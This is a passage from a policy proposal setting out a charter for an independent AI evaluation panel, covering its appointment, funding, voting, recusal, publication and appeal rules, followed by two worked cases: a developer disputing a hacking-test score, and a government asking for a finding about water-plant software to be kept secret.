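| Appointment | The council holds an open call, has reviewers read the first round blind, and appoints members for three years, renewable once. It also appoints three reserves. No government, developer or employer has a veto. | Combines the UN's open call with CMIP's blind review |
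| Funding | Members receive pay. No funder supplies more than a quarter of the budget. Developers may pay a fixed annual fee into a common fund, but may not choose or pay their testers. | Prevents dependence on one sponsor, a weakness of CMIP's project office |
| Voting | The panel seeks consensus. If that fails, a decision needs eight members present and two-thirds of those present. Two teams must try a test on the same model before it enters the core. | Settles in advance how to count the votes |
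| Recusal | Nobody with a job, shares or a paid contract at a developer may vote. Members also stand aside from decisions on tests they designed or on requests from their own employer. The other members decide doubtful cases, including those of the chair. | Goes beyond disclosure, which has not ended disputes at the UN |
| Publication | The panel announces each test round in advance and publishes every score with its conditions and uncertainty. Developers get ten working days to correct facts. The panel may withhold dangerous details or live questions, but records each omission in a public register with its reason and review date. | Makes a missing result visible |
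| Appeals | Three outside reviewers check within ten working days whether the testers followed the method, and may rerun part of the test. Objections to the design go to the whole panel in public. | Separates an urgent score from a longer scientific argument |

Without reserves, recusals could stop the panel from working. If four of the eleven members stood aside, the remaining seven would be one short of a quorum. A reserve could take an empty seat, and six of the eight would then have to agree. Because of the limit on funding, the panel would need at least four funders, which may delay its start but would help it survive the loss of one.

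The council and a few institutes could adopt the charter by agreement, without a treaty. Each developer could sign a separate contract covering access, confidentiality and staff contact with evaluators. The rules on staff contact would be meant to avoid another dispute like the one over the OpenAI dismissals. Antitrust limits on what rivals may discuss would also apply to the advisers.

#### A developer disputes a test

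Suppose an institute tests a new model on 50 hacking tasks, and the model completes 31 of them. The developer complains that the testers allowed five attempts on some tasks, although the published method allows three, and that the tasks are too artificial to show any danger to real networks.

The reviewers can settle the first complaint from the records. They find that the testers made the mistake on ten tasks. The model had completed seven of these, but with three attempts it completes only four. The corrected score is 28 out of 50, or 56%, and the panel publishes it with an explanation of the change.

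The second complaint needs a scientific judgement, so it goes to the panel. Any member who designed the test stands aside. The developer presents its evidence in public where possible, and specialists compare the tasks with attacks on realistic networks. If the panel agrees with the developer, two teams try a new version of the test before it replaces the old one. The 56% score stays on record as a result of the old version, with a note about that version's weakness.

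The charter handles the first complaint well but is slower to address the second, so a poor test could influence release decisions for months while the panel considers a replacement. The panel could suspend the test, but it should suspend it for all developers and keep the earlier scores public. Otherwise, a company could get a bad result removed by arguing that the test was never valid.

#### A government asks for secrecy

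In the second case, a government institute finds that an unreleased model can break into software that controls water plants. The government asks the panel to withhold the result until the software's maker has fixed the flaw.

The request is partly reasonable. Canada's institute has argued that evaluators should be as transparent as possible while withholding dangerous details, a position UK AISI summarises as "selective disclosure". Under the charter, the panel could keep the software's name and the method of attack secret for 90 days. It would still publish the model's name, the type of test and a broad result, and the register would record that the government had asked for more secrecy. Any panel member who works for that government would take no part in the decision.

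The government might want the panel to hide the entire result because the model came from an important national company. The panel should refuse, since embarrassment is not a danger to the public. But the charter cannot override national law, so if a court or a secrecy rule stopped the institute from sharing the result, the panel could report only that it was missing from a test round already announced.

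Readers could see the gap and ask about it. The panel could also ask an evaluator in another country to repeat the test, which would be fairly easy once the developer had released the model. Before release, the evaluator would need the developer's permission, and the same government might also forbid the developer from giving it. The charter could make suppression easier to notice, but it couldn't guarantee that the public would learn the result in time.
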